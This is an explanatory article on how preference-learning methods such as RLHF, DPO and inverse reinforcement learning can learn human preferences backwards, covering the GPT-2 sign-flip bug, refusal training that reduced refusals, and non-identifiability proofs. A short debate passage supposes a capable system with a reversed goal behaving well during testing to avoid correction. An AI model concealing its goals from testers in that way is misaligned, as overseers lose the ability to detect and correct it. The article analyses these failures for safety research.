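# How systems that learn human preferences can learn them backwards

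## Learning preferences from feedback, and what it means to learn them backwards

A value learner is a system that uses people's behaviour or feedback to infer what they want, so that it can act on it. Engineers build such systems because, for most tasks of interest, nobody can state a rule that rewards every good outcome and no bad one. The learner estimates a reward function, which gives each outcome a number, higher for what people want more. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the best-known version of the method as an important tool for deploying the latest machine learning systems.

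A learned reward function can be wrong because it is vague or leaves out something people care about. It can also be backwards, meaning that the learner has picked up what people care about but attached the wrong sign to it.

### Watching people and asking them

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Behaviour alone does not determine the reward function, so the learner also has to assume something about the person's planner, the rule (rational or not) the person uses to turn preferences into actions. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) lists the usual assumptions, all of which take the person to act optimally, with or without some noise.

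The other way to learn people's preferences is to ask them. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had people read four continuations of a text and pick the best. They asked for choices because people had trouble giving consistent absolute grades. They used the choices to train a reward model, a network that scores each continuation to predict which one people would prefer. With 5,000 choices, they tuned GPT-2, an early language model, to write in a positive tone, and people preferred its output to the untuned model's 88% of the time.

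Lambert notes that researchers often treat learning from comparisons and learning from demonstrations as separate fields, although the high-level problem is the same. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) describes both with one formula. A person chooses from a set of options, and the probability of choosing option c is proportional to exp(β·r(c)), where r(c) is the option's reward and β is how reliably the person chooses well. This model, called noisy or Boltzmann rationality, assumes that people choose better options more often but make random mistakes. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they almost always take the best option. In a comparison, the options are the two items shown to the person, while in a demonstration they are all the ways the person could have acted.

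Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot crossing a room that has a rug in it. A person sees two paths to the goal, one over the rug and one around it, and picks the path around. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, that answer eliminates the half of the candidate reward functions in which going over the rug is good. It gives no information about the goal, because both paths reach it. A demonstration of the same path eliminates more candidates, including those in which reaching the goal is bad, because some alternative paths never reach it. The single comparison determines the sign of the weight on going over the rug, so if someone records the answer the wrong way round, the learner discards the half that contains the true reward.

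### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which is noisy rationality with two options and β set to 1:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The difference r(A) − r(B) is the margin, and σ is the logistic curve, which turns any number into a probability. If a reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1, the margin is 1, σ(1) is about 0.73, and the model predicts that 73 people in a hundred would choose A. Scores of 12 and 11 yield the same prediction because the margin is still 1. Scores of −2 and −1 have a margin of −1, which yields 27 in a hundred.

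Training adjusts the network so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible. For each pair the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B. Training pushes on the margin with a strength equal to 1 minus the probability the model gave to the actual choice. That strength is 0.27 if the person chose A and 0.73 if the person chose B. The push is therefore strongest for pairs that the model orders differently from the labels.

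The loss doesn't show whether the labels are reversed. If someone swaps "chosen" and "rejected" in every pair of a dataset, the loss of −r on each swapped pair equals the loss of r on the original pair. Reward models usually end in a linear layer, so a network that can represent r can also represent −r by negating that layer's weights. Training on the swapped data can therefore go as smoothly as before and produce −r, with nothing unusual in the loss curve.

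### From scores to behaviour

The next step adjusts a language model so that its answers score higher. The usual objective includes a KL penalty, a term that keeps the model's outputs close to those of a reference model, normally the same model before this stage. Ziegler and colleagues maximise r − β·log(π/ρ), where r is the answer's score from the reward model, π is its probability under the model in training, and ρ is its probability under the reference model. Here β sets the strength of the penalty and is unrelated to rationality. One reason they give for the penalty is that a reward model is only valid near the kind of text it learned from.

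*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that this training would ideally give each answer a probability equal to its reference probability times exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference, and the better one's reward is higher by 1. With β = 0.5, training gives the better answer a probability of 88%, or 12% if the reward has the wrong sign. With a weaker penalty, β = 0.1, these probabilities are above 99.99% and below 0.01%. A KL penalty therefore limits how far a reversed reward can move behaviour, but it doesn't correct the sign.

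Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues solve the equation above for the reward. The result is β times the log of the ratio of an answer's probability under the new model to its probability under the reference model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels in the margin. They put that margin into the Bradley–Terry loss, and the reference model keeps the KL constraint in place implicitly, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also explains. Under DPO, a margin has the wrong sign when training has raised the worse answer's probability, relative to the reference model, by a larger factor than the better answer's.

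### Full and partial reversal

In a full reversal, the learned reward ranks every pair of outcomes in the opposite order to the true reward. In a partial reversal, it does this only for an identifiable class of pairs and ranks the rest correctly.

Adding a constant to a reward function leaves the ordering unchanged. With DPO and reward models, the constant can differ from prompt to prompt, since people only compare answers to the same prompt. Multiplying by a positive number also preserves the ordering, but it changes how confident the predictions are. Doubling the scores in the example above moves the prediction from 73% to 88%. Multiplying by a negative number reverses the order of every pair.

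Numerical closeness is therefore a poor guide to whether two reward functions have the same ordering. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that multiplying a reward function by a tiny ε and by −ε gives two functions that have opposite orderings but can be arbitrarily close together. For example, the scores 0.01, 0 and −0.01 differ from their own reversal by at most 0.02, but they differ by up to 0.99 from 1, 0 and −1, which have the same ordering.

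*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives a small constructed example of a partial reversal, with eight possible actions described by six features. The learned and true rewards both give three of the features a weight of 1.0. The other three have a learned weight of 0.4 and a true weight of −0.1, so the learned reward along those features is −4 times the true one. Six of the actions involve only the features on which the rewards agree, and the other two involve only the reversed features. Those two have the highest learned rewards, so a system that optimises the learned reward chooses them even though their true rewards are negative.

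Such a case can escape notice, as counting pairs shows. Eight actions make 28 pairs. The learned reward correctly orders the 15 pairs among the six ordinary actions. It misorders the six pairs that compare a reversed action with a truly good one, and it cannot order the two reversed actions correctly. It is therefore right on between 15 and 21 of the 28 pairs, or 54% to 75%. With that accuracy it looks like a mediocre reward model that does better than chance, even though the actions it scores highest are bad.

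Both definitions assume there is a true reward function to reverse. Lambert is sceptical about how well that assumption fits people, whose preferences drift, depend on how the options appear on a screen, and do not obviously reduce to a single number. If people have no stable preference between two options, a learner cannot get their order backwards, though it can be wrong about them in other ways.

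### How to measure a reversal

Pairwise accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the learner ranks the truly preferred option higher. On balanced pairs, 50% is chance, and a learner that scores 50% everywhere has learned nothing usable about the ordering. A learner that scores 0% has learned the whole ordering backwards. Negating its scores would raise its accuracy to 100%, and would likewise turn 10% into 90%. Knowing whether to negate the scores takes only one bit of information, but that bit has to come from outside the data that produced the error. If only one class of comparisons is reversed, one also needs to know which comparisons belong to it.

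A low score is stronger evidence of a reversal when the test has more pairs. On 100 independent pairs, the standard error around chance is 5 percentage points, so 45% is unremarkable and 30% is strong evidence of a reversal. Random errors in the test labels pull scores toward 50%. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, a fully reversed learner scores 25% and a perfect one 75%. Such errors are to be expected, since members of Ziegler's team agreed with one another only about 60% of the time when they made the same four-way choices, compared with 25% for random guessing.

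The size of a margin shows how confident the model is. *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025), which applies inverse reinforcement learning to language models, groups pairs with a negative margin with near-ties as "failures" of the learned reward. Studying reversals requires separating the two, because a margin of −0.01 means the model gives both answers nearly equal probability, while at −3 it gives the truly preferred answer a probability of under 5%. A whole class of pairs with margins near −3 suggests a wrong sign more than a shortage of data.

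Rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree. It is +1 when they are the same, 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when they are opposite. Kendall's version, with no ties, equals twice the pairwise accuracy minus one. Skalse and colleagues also discuss an earlier distance between reward functions, based on ordinary correlation ρ. After some standardisation, this distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 when the two functions agree perfectly and reaches its maximum of 1 when ρ = −1.

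A learned reward can do better on one of these measures and worse on another. Patel and colleagues tried several ways of recovering the reward behind a language model trained against toxic output. The variant that was best at telling preferred outputs from rejected ones had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.80, against 0.76 for the ordinary method. But it was further from the true reward on their standardised distance, at 0.82 against 0.71. All such figures also hold only for the data used in the test. Skalse and colleagues stress that optimising a learned reward shifts the distribution, and in the eight-action example the shift leads directly to the two reversed actions.

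### Where a reversal can enter

The feedback itself can be backwards, when the recorded preference is the opposite of the real one. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes a DPO-style loss that models the flipping along with the preferences, and proves that this loss has the same minimum on flipped data as the ordinary loss has on clean data. Its guarantee that the estimates of flipping converge quickly assumes a reward model or language model that already predicts the true preferences accurately, so here too the correction depends on something other than the flipped labels.

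A system can learn preferences backwards from an accurate record of what people did if it misreads that record. Skalse and Abate show that inverse reinforcement learning recovers the right preference ordering when it has a correct model of a noisily rational person. But they also prove that two reward functions can produce almost identical behaviour even when the distance between them is arbitrarily close to 1, where 0 means the same ordering and 1 means the opposite. This holds for a wide class of planners, including noisily rational ones.

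The case of a nearly indifferent person shows why. With a margin of 0.01 in favour of A, the person chooses A 50.25% of the time, and with the opposite preference 49.75%. It takes about 160,000 choices for either rate to differ from 50% by two standard errors. If the person also has a slight habit, unknown to the learner, that lowers the share of A by half a percentage point, the learner infers the opposite preference, and more data only make it more certain. The person loses little here because the preference was so faint, and a worst-case theorem is not evidence that reversals are common. But it does rule out a general guarantee that a small error about the planner causes only a small error in the reward. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that if the learner has to work out the planner as well, opposite preferences can fit exactly the same behaviour.

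Finally, a system can receive correct feedback and infer the right preferences from it, but then use the result incorrectly. In OpenAI's work on GPT-2, for example, a bug flipped the sign of the reward during training.

Comparisons with independently established answers help to tell these apart. If the collected labels disagree with those answers most of the time, the feedback is reversed. If the labels agree with them but the learned reward does not, the error is in the inference. If the learned reward also agrees but the trained system still produces the worse answers, the error is in how the reward is used. Checking only the final behaviour is less informative because two sign errors cancel. A system with flipped labels and a flipped sign in its training code behaves well until someone fixes one of the two.

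## A sign error in GPT-2 training, and refusal training that reduced refusals

Ziegler and colleagues were tuning GPT-2 to continue book excerpts in a positive tone when a reorganisation of their code flipped the sign of the reward. The same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. The two errors cancelled for the penalty, so GPT-2 kept writing natural English, but the reward stayed reversed and training favoured the texts that the reward model scored lowest.

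The team had told its labellers to pick the most positive and happy continuation, and to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative even if its tone was positive. With the sign reversed, GPT-2 quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when it started from an innocent excerpt. The researchers were asleep and found out only after training had finished.

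The labels and the reward model were both right, at least about explicit text, so more labels would not have helped and may have done harm. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that labellers should have been able to stop the run, as workers on a Toyota assembly line can by pulling the Andon cord. That implies labellers were seeing samples during training, as they did in the team's "online" runs, where the researchers periodically retrained the reward model on new judgements. If so, each correct judgement against an explicit text lowered the score of such texts, and the reversed training then rewarded them more.

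The online runs also measured how often labellers preferred the model in training to the original, which could have exposed the problem. At a steady rate, labellers were shown two continuations from each model and chose among them. A model that writes only explicit text should lose nearly all of these comparisons. A rule that automatically halts training when the new model's win rate falls well below half would work even while everyone was asleep.

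### The four combinations of signs

The intended objective, r − β·log(π/ρ), ideally makes each text's probability proportional to ρ·exp(r/β). Reversing only the reward's sign makes it proportional to ρ·exp(−r/β) instead. A constructed example with three texts and β = 0.5 shows the size of the difference.

| Text | Reward r | Reference model ρ | Intended training | Reward flipped, penalty intact |
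|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 1 | 60% | 91.9% | 0.3% |
| Neutral | 0 | 39% | 8.1% | 1.3% |
| Explicit | −4 | 1% | 0.00007% | 98.4% |

In the last column, the explicit text starts with a probability of 0.01, and the flipped reward multiplies it by e^8, or about 2,981. This gives it a weight of 29.8, compared with 0.39 for the neutral text and 0.08 for the cheerful one. A stronger penalty lowers the explicit text's final probability to 47% at β = 1 and 9% at β = 2, but it also weakens the intended training.

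The penalty kept GPT-2 fluent, but labellers hate a great deal of fluent text. Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β in their sentiment runs to hold the KL divergence, the average of log(π/ρ) over the model's own outputs, at 10. Confining a model to a class of texts that the reference model produces with probability p requires a KL divergence of −log p. A divergence of 10 is therefore enough for a model to write nothing but texts from a class that the reference model produces once in about 22,000 attempts.

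If the penalty also turns into a bonus, the objective becomes −r + β·log(π/ρ), and training favours texts that the reference model finds improbable. The best policy then puts all the probability on the single text with the highest value of −r − β·log ρ. Among the three texts above, that is still the explicit one, but only because the example contains no gibberish. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the continuations were 24 tokens long. Since the probabilities of all possible continuations add up to 1, their average is 50,257^−24, or about 10^−113. With β = 0.5, a string that improbable gets a bonus of 130, while the explicit text's reward contributes 4. Nearly all such strings are gibberish, so the best policy would almost certainly produce gibberish, as it would if the reward kept its correct sign and only the penalty flipped.

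This explains why Ziegler and colleagues found their bug remarkable. Negating the whole objective by mistake turns the penalty into a bonus and produces nonsense, which is easy to recognise as a bug. The paper does not include the faulty code, but flipping the sign of the penalty and then the sign of the whole objective would produce what the team saw. The result, −(r + β·log(π/ρ)), equals −r − β·log(π/ρ), which keeps the penalty but reverses the reward.

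Samples from a run without the penalty support the idea that the penalty kept the text fluent. That run used a correctly signed reward from a classifier of product reviews, and the model responded to a sentence about a woman's love for a man with "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

### Whether the same mistake would matter in a very capable system

The bug has contributed to a debate about what a reversed sign would do in a system far more capable than GPT-2. Those who expect little harm argue that a system trained from scratch on the opposite of what its engineers want will most likely fail to learn anything useful. If it does learn, they expect it to misbehave so early and so obviously that someone switches it off, because a system in the early stages of training lacks the skill at deception needed to hide a reversed goal. They add that a catastrophe would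 require an accurate description of human values, effective optimisation and no error except the sign, which they consider an unlikely combination.

Those who worry more imagine a different kind of system, one that already knows a great deal about the world when engineers install a finished goal in it. A wrong sign would not make that system less competent, and it might behave well during testing because it could predict that its testers would otherwise correct it. Training might also move too fast for people to check, or an update after release might introduce the error. They also point out that something close to the unlikely combination happened with GPT-2. Those who worry less reply that engineers probably won't build systems with a separate slot for the goal. If they did, writing down the right goal would be the larger problem, and a wrong sign would be only a special case of it.

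The GPT-2 case partly supports both sides. The model had learned to write before it received any reward, so it stayed fluent when the sign was reversed. The worried side is right about this, and the point applies to any model trained first on text and then on preferences. As the other side would predict, the failure was obvious to anyone who read a few samples, but the run still went to the end. Early detection works only if a person or an automatic check is monitoring the output. The GPT-2 bug is no evidence about whether early detection would still work on a system that can recognise a test.

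### Goals that cannot reverse into the worst outcome

Two years before the GPT-2 paper, Yudkowsky (2017), in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, proposed designing advanced systems so that no single flipped sign could lead to outcomes worse than everyone's quick death. If a system contains an exact statement V of what people value, one flipped sign could make it pursue −V. Including V is dangerous even with the right sign, because the outcome V ranks lowest is the most effective threat for anyone trying to extort something from the system.

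He first considers adding a decoy to the system's goal, making it U = V + W, where W rates some meaningless event, such as the existence of a piece of paper with a particular string of characters on it, as the worst thing that can happen. If the sign flips, the system fills the universe with those pieces of paper. That would still kill everyone, but it would be no worse than other outcomes in which everyone dies.

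Yudkowsky thinks the decoy would fail. A system able to design its own successor could work out that the paper is dangerous only because the system's goal mentions it. The easiest way to prevent the event would be to leave W out of the successor's goal, which would also remove the protection. A possible repair is to choose an event that people don't care about but that would happen at least once anyway, so that W still has some use. The designer then has to set the weight of W so that the system puts only a little effort into preventing the event and doesn't neglect V. That looks hard, since W also has to outweigh the worst of V for a reversed system to pursue W instead.

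He prefers to give an early system no description of fates worse than death, so that reversing its goal would not make it pursue one. The system would carry out limited tasks and avoid all side effects except those its operators had approved. He accepts that any system powerful enough to be useful is close to one that could kill everyone, and that engineers can only guard against that error as they would against any other. Fates worse than death are a much smaller set of outcomes, so he thinks a design can stay well away from them.

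A system that learns all human values also learns what it needs to find the worst outcome under those values, and Yudkowsky concludes that early systems should not aim to learn them all. He allows a possible exception for systems that learn from labelled examples, provided the labellers give death and everything worse the same label, "bad".

Giving bad and worse texts the same score limits the harm from a sign flip, but it also weakens the intended training. Suppose the labellers in the three-text example score both the explicit text and the neutral one 0. A flipped reward then raises the explicit text's probability from 1% to only 2.1%, instead of 98.4%. But the intended training lowers it only to 0.2%, instead of below one in a million. Comparisons also make it hard not to distinguish between bad texts, because a labeller who has to choose the best of four reveals that the others are worse.

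### Refusal training that made models comply

Training can also push behaviour the wrong way when the labels and code are correct. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used direct preference optimization (DPO) to try to increase refusals in two small chat models that already refused most unsafe requests. For each of several hundred unsafe prompts, they sampled two answers from the model being trained. A judge model classified each answer as a refusal or not, and refusals were preferred over other answers. If both answers were of the same type, the preferred answer was the one a reward model scored higher.

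On the training prompts, Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. Llama had twice refused to write an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme before training, but wrote it afterwards. These runs trained the models only to refuse, so safety training's usual trade-off between refusal and helpfulness can't explain the drop.

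DPO's loss depends on the gap between the log probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers. That gap can widen while both probabilities fall, and the lost probability then goes to other answers. Razin and colleagues call the fall in the preferred answer's probability likelihood displacement. It does little harm if the probability goes to answers with the same meaning, but they call it catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones, such as answers with the opposite meaning. The models already refused so often that both answers were refusals in more than 70% of the pairs, so the probability those refusals lost could go to answers that complied.

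The geometry is simple when answers are one word long. A language model has an internal vector h for its current position in the text and a vector W for each token. The inner product of h and W measures how well they line up and determines how probable the token is. To make "No" more probable relative to "Never", training moves h in the direction W(No) − W(Never). This also makes any other token more probable to the extent that its vector lines up with that difference.

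Suppose the first coordinate of each vector measures disagreement and the second measures emphasis, with "No" at (1, 0), "Never" at (1.5, 1) and "Yes" at (−1, 0). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (−0.5, −1), which points away from both emphasis and disagreement, because "Never" is the stronger denial. Moving h by twice that difference changes the score of "No" by −1, "Never" by −3.5 and "Yes" by +1. If their probabilities started at 60%, 20% and 20%, they end at about 29%, under 1% and 71%.

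This training has succeeded by the usual measures. The model ranks "No" above "Never", so its pairwise accuracy on the training data is perfect, and with β = 0.1 the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.58. But DPO's implicit reward, β·log(π/ρ), is +0.13 for "Yes" and −0.07 for "No", so it ranks these two responses backwards. The training data didn't compare them.

Razin and colleagues observed the effect in real models after training each on a single prompt. The prompt asked whether the model would say a given statement, and it had a one-word preferred answer and a one-word rejected answer. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, and the probability of "Yes" rose. When the two answers had opposite meanings, the probability of the preferred answer could fall just as far without harm. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes"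 over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but variants such as lower-case "yes" took its place.

The harmful shifts in these one-word runs were short-lived. In OLMo-1B, "Yes" had gained after five training steps in all eight runs where the loss fell steadily, by 0.40 on average. By step 25, spellings of "no" were gaining instead. In Llama-3-8B, trained to prefer "Sure" over "Yes", the words "No" and "Never" each ranked among the biggest gainers in only one of five such runs, again at step five. The refusal training was also short, at roughly a dozen updates (about 370 prompts in batches of 32), although it used a much higher learning rate. It is unclear whether longer training would have brought some of the refusals back.

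### Choosing pairs that differ

Longer answers pass through many internal vectors, and according to Razin and colleagues' analysis the preferred answer tends to lose more probability the more its vectors resemble those of the rejected one. They turn this into a score for each pair, the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES:

CHES = ⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖²

Here H⁺ is the sum of the model's internal vectors over the preferred answer, and H⁻ is the same sum over the rejected answer. The first term is their inner product, and the second subtracts the squared length of H⁺. A higher score means the model represents the two answers more similarly. The score depends on the model, so the same pair can be harmless for one model and risky for another. Computing it takes one pass over the data and no training.

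The derivation treats the internal vectors as if training could adjust each one freely, describes only the momentary direction of change, and replaces a set of coefficients with 1 because most of them are positive (over 69% on average). Because of these simplifications, Razin and colleagues checked the score against actual training. They took groups of 512 pairs at five levels of CHES from two general preference datasets and trained on each group separately. In the larger models' runs on the UltraFeedback dataset, ranking the groups by CHES gave exactly the same order as ranking them by how much the probability of the preferred answers fell. Neither the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other nor the similarity of the final internal vectors predicted this drop in probability.

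For the refusal data, they corrected the score for answer length and kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, about 18 pairs. Both models refused more often after training on those pairs. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but refusals fell again when they kept more. Adding a term to the loss that directly rewards the preferred answer's probability also prevented the drop, though it raised refusals less than filtering did. So did training on pairs from a variety of models in which human labellers had marked one answer as a refusal and the other as compliance.

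Displacement still occurred after filtering. In Gemma, the log probability of the preferred answers fell by an average of 45.7 with the filtered data, compared with 59.2 with the full data. Since refusals rose, much of the lost probability must have gone to other refusals. Checking whether preferred answers lose probability is therefore not enough to tell a harmful run from a useful one. That also requires sampling the model's answers and counting refusals.

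The larger model's refusal rate fell by 41 percentage points and the smaller one's by 26, but the models differ in too many ways for this to reveal much about the effect of size. Razin and colleagues do not claim that the problem is universal, and they note that DPO has often improved how well models follow instructions. Their refusal experiment is close to a worst case, because the models were already good at the task and generated both answers themselves. But that situation is common, since developers often run several rounds of preference training on a model's own outputs.

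Reversing a sign would fix the GPT-2 bug but not this failure. Swapping the labels in the one-word example would make "Yes" less likely, but with full-length refusals the choice of label seems to matter little. Razin and colleagues got similar results when they broke ties between answers of the same type at random.

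## One set of behaviour, two opposite preferences

The GPT-2 bug reversed a reward learned from largely correct labels. A value learner that must infer a person's planner from their behaviour has a more basic problem, because opposite preferences can fit the same behaviour.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves this even for a learner that already knows the person's policy π, meaning what the person would do in every situation. The learner can predict every action perfectly and only has to split the policy into two parts. One is a reward function R, which gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. The other is a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The pair (p, R) is compatible with the policy if p(R) = π.

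Every reward function belongs to some compatible pair, since a planner that ignores its input and always returns π will fit any reward at all. Reversals come from a less artificial construction. The negated planner, −p, does with any reward what p does with the opposite reward:

−p(R) = p(−R)

If the negated planner receives the negated reward, the minus signs cancel:

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

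Suppose someone picks tea over coffee every morning. They may like tea and choose what they like. They may also hate tea and always choose what they hate, which reverses both the preference and the way they choose. Or they may not care and order tea out of habit, and a habitual choice is compatible with any preference. A system that accepts the first explanation will stock the kitchen with tea, while one that accepts the second will throw the tea out and serve coffee.

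The symmetry holds even when choices aren't perfectly consistent. Under noisy rationality, the probability of tea is σ(β·g), where β is the person's rationality and g is the reward for tea minus the reward for coffee. With β = 1 and g = 2, the person picks tea 88% of the time. With β = −1 and g = −2, the product is still 2, so the prediction is still 88%. The same holds for any number of options, because rationality and reward appear in Jeon and colleagues' formula only as a product.

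More observation can't separate the two explanations. Any possible observation is equally likely under both, so by Bayes' rule even a million mornings of observation would leave the odds between them unchanged. A more capable learner would predict the person better and search through more explanations, but it would find both of these and have no evidence favouring either. Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra assumption.

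The older ambiguities of inverse reinforcement learning are milder because they don't reverse the person's preferences. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the standard result for a noisily rational person whose planner the learner knows. However rich the data, the learner can recover the reward only up to a "shaping" term, which adds reward for entering certain situations and subtracts the same amount for leaving them, after discounting. From any given starting point, this term changes the value of every policy by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. The sign of the reward becomes ambiguous only when the learner doesn't know the planner.

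### Why the simplest explanation does not settle the sign

When several explanations fit the data, a learner would normally prefer the simplest, and the negated pair looks contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the pair. This length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language that needs one character for the true pair and an enormous program for any other. So they consider only "reasonable" languages, in which a few basic operations add at most c bits to a program. These operations include applying a planner to a reward, negating both members of a pair, and building a planner that always returns a given policy. How small c must be for a language to count as reasonable is a matter of judgement.

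They prove in Proposition 8 that the complexities of (p, R) and (−p, −R) differ by at most c in such a language. This is because a program that outputs either pair will output the other if one adds an instruction to negate both members.

A difference of c bits can still matter. If a learner halves an explanation's prior probability for each extra bit, a five-bit difference favours the shorter explanation by 32 to 1. But the proposition doesn't establish which of the two pairs is shorter. Searching for the worst option takes as much code as searching for the best, and a list of dislikes is as long as a list of likes. So if the pair with the correct preferences is shorter, that may be due more to the programming language than to the person.

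Critics have objected that this argument would discredit Occam's razor everywhere. One could negate both the laws of physics and the initial conditions of the universe so that the negations cancel out, and nobody thinks this prevents physicists from preferring simple theories. The double negation does no harm in physics because physicists use laws and initial conditions together to make predictions, but a value learner separates the reward from the rest of the pair and optimises it alone, so nothing cancels a negation in the reward. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* draws a similar distinction between attributing preferences to people in order to predict their behaviour and doing so in order to satisfy those preferences.

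Simplicity also favours some pairs that are clearly implausible as descriptions of a person. One combines a reward of 1 for whatever the person actually does, and 0 for anything else, with a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward. This pair implies that the person never makes a mistake, so a system that optimised its reward would copy all the person's actual mistakes. Negating both the reward and the planner implies that the person always does the worst possible thing, and a system that optimised the negated reward would do anything except what the person does. Describing either pair takes only the policy and a few more instructions, so Armstrong and Mindermann can prove that both are among the simplest compatible pairs.

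They also claim that the true pair, the one that matches human judgements about what is rational, is more complex than these. They call this a conjecture and argue for it mostly qualitatively, because formally defining the true pair would come close to solving the problem. The true pair has to include the exact size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. The pair would have to account for that difference. Judgements of rationality also vary between cultures, between people, and in the same person from one occasion to the next. People have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to get from behaviour to preferences.

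These arguments show that the true pair is complex, but the conjecture holds only if it is more complex than the shortest program that produces the behaviour. If people's brains contain something like goals and a process for pursuing them, the true pair could be that shortest program. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* responds that biases and preferences together contain more information than behaviour does, so a learner needs extra information to find them. But every program that produces the behaviour, including the shortest, contains details that the behaviour doesn't determine, so this doesn't settle the matter either.

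A full reversal is possible whether or not the conjecture is true, because even if the true pair is the simplest, its negation is at most c bits longer.

The proofs apply to Kolmogorov complexity, which no practical system can compute. Armstrong and Mindermann extend the result about the absurdly simple pairs to complexity measures that also count running time, with some added assumptions. In his introduction to a reprint of Armstrong's informal version of the argument, Rohin Shah notes that the proof doesn't clearly carry over to regularisation, the methods machine learning uses to favour simple models. He thinks it still suggests that regularisation would fail too.

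### What a wrong sign can cost

A learner that can't tell which sign is right might try to act safely under both. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem to show that this approach has limits. The theorem comes from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies agents that see a distorted version of their true reward. An agent's regret is how much less reward it gets than if it had known the true reward from the start. The theorem shows that if any reward and any distortion are possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

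The proof pairs each reward function with its reverse. When rewards run from 0 to 1, the reverse of R is 1 − R. For each distortion of R, there is a distortion of 1 − R that looks the same to the agent. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both cases, and its total rewards in the two cases add up to the number of steps.

A system serves someone a drink on each of 100 days. Either tea is worth 1 to them and coffee 0, or the reverse. If the system always serves tea, its regret is 0 in one case and 100 in the other. If it serves each drink on 50 days, its regret is 50 in both cases, and no plan has a lower worst-case regret. If the two cases are equally likely, every plan has an expected regret of 50.

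Everitt and colleagues find the theorem unsurprising, because allowing every distortion removes any connection between what the agent sees and what is true. They treat it as a reason to state exactly what connection one assumes. They get positive results by assuming that the designers know certain states are free of distortion and that only a limited number of the others are distorted.

*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes choosing whatever does best under the least favourable reward that fits the feedback. This is sensible when the rewards that fit agree about most things. If they include a reward and its exact reverse, the method leads to the 50–50 plan in the example, which guarantees half of the possible reward, but the method learns nothing from the person's behaviour.

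### Assuming that people are mostly rational

A learner can rule out the full reversal by assuming only that people satisfy their own preferences better than they would by acting at random. The person who picks tea 88% of the time meets this condition if they like tea and fails it if they hate tea. Except in an exact tie, only one of R and −R meets the condition, so the learner can tell which of the two to infer.

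Ordinary preference learning already assumes that people tend to choose what they prefer, through the Bradley–Terry model or the usual models of inverse reinforcement learning. This rules out the interpretation that labellers choose what they hate. The engineers' assumption determines the sign of the learned preferences, because without it the opposite preferences would fit the data just as well.

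A learner can also reverse the preferences in only some situations and still fit the behaviour exactly. Let D be a class of situations, and let R_D be the reward R with its sign changed inside D. Define a new planner by p_D(R) = p(R_D). Changing the sign inside D twice restores the original reward, so p_D(R_D) = p(R) = π. The pair (p_D, R_D) describes someone who acts against their own interest in D and sensibly everywhere else. Armstrong and Mindermann similarly use one explanation for some situations and another for the rest, to get round a proposed rule that the planner and the reward should be about equally complex.

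The number of such explanations grows quickly as a person's life is divided into more areas. With eleven equally important areas, in each of which the person may be pursuing either what they want or the opposite, there are 2,048 combinations, all compatible with the same behaviour. Assuming that the person acts in their own interest in most areas rules out half of them, leaving 1,024, of which only one is right. Eleven of the others reverse a single area, so they still have the person getting what they want in ten areas out of eleven, well above chance.

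A learner can sometimes check a person's preferences in one area against their preferences in another. Suppose a person buys tea at £3 but not at £8, and the learner assumes that people want to keep their money. Someone who hated tea and always took the worst option would buy more eagerly at £8, so the learner can rule that explanation out. But it can't rule out someone who is careful with money but craves tea, and will pay up to a certain price for it even though it makes them worse off.

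A preference for simple explanations gives some protection here, because each exception makes the planner longer. But it also counts against real exceptions, such as habits that people would rather not have. A learner can get someone's preferences backwards in one area of life either by treating such a habit as a preference, which assumes too much rationality, or by inventing an exception, which assumes too little.

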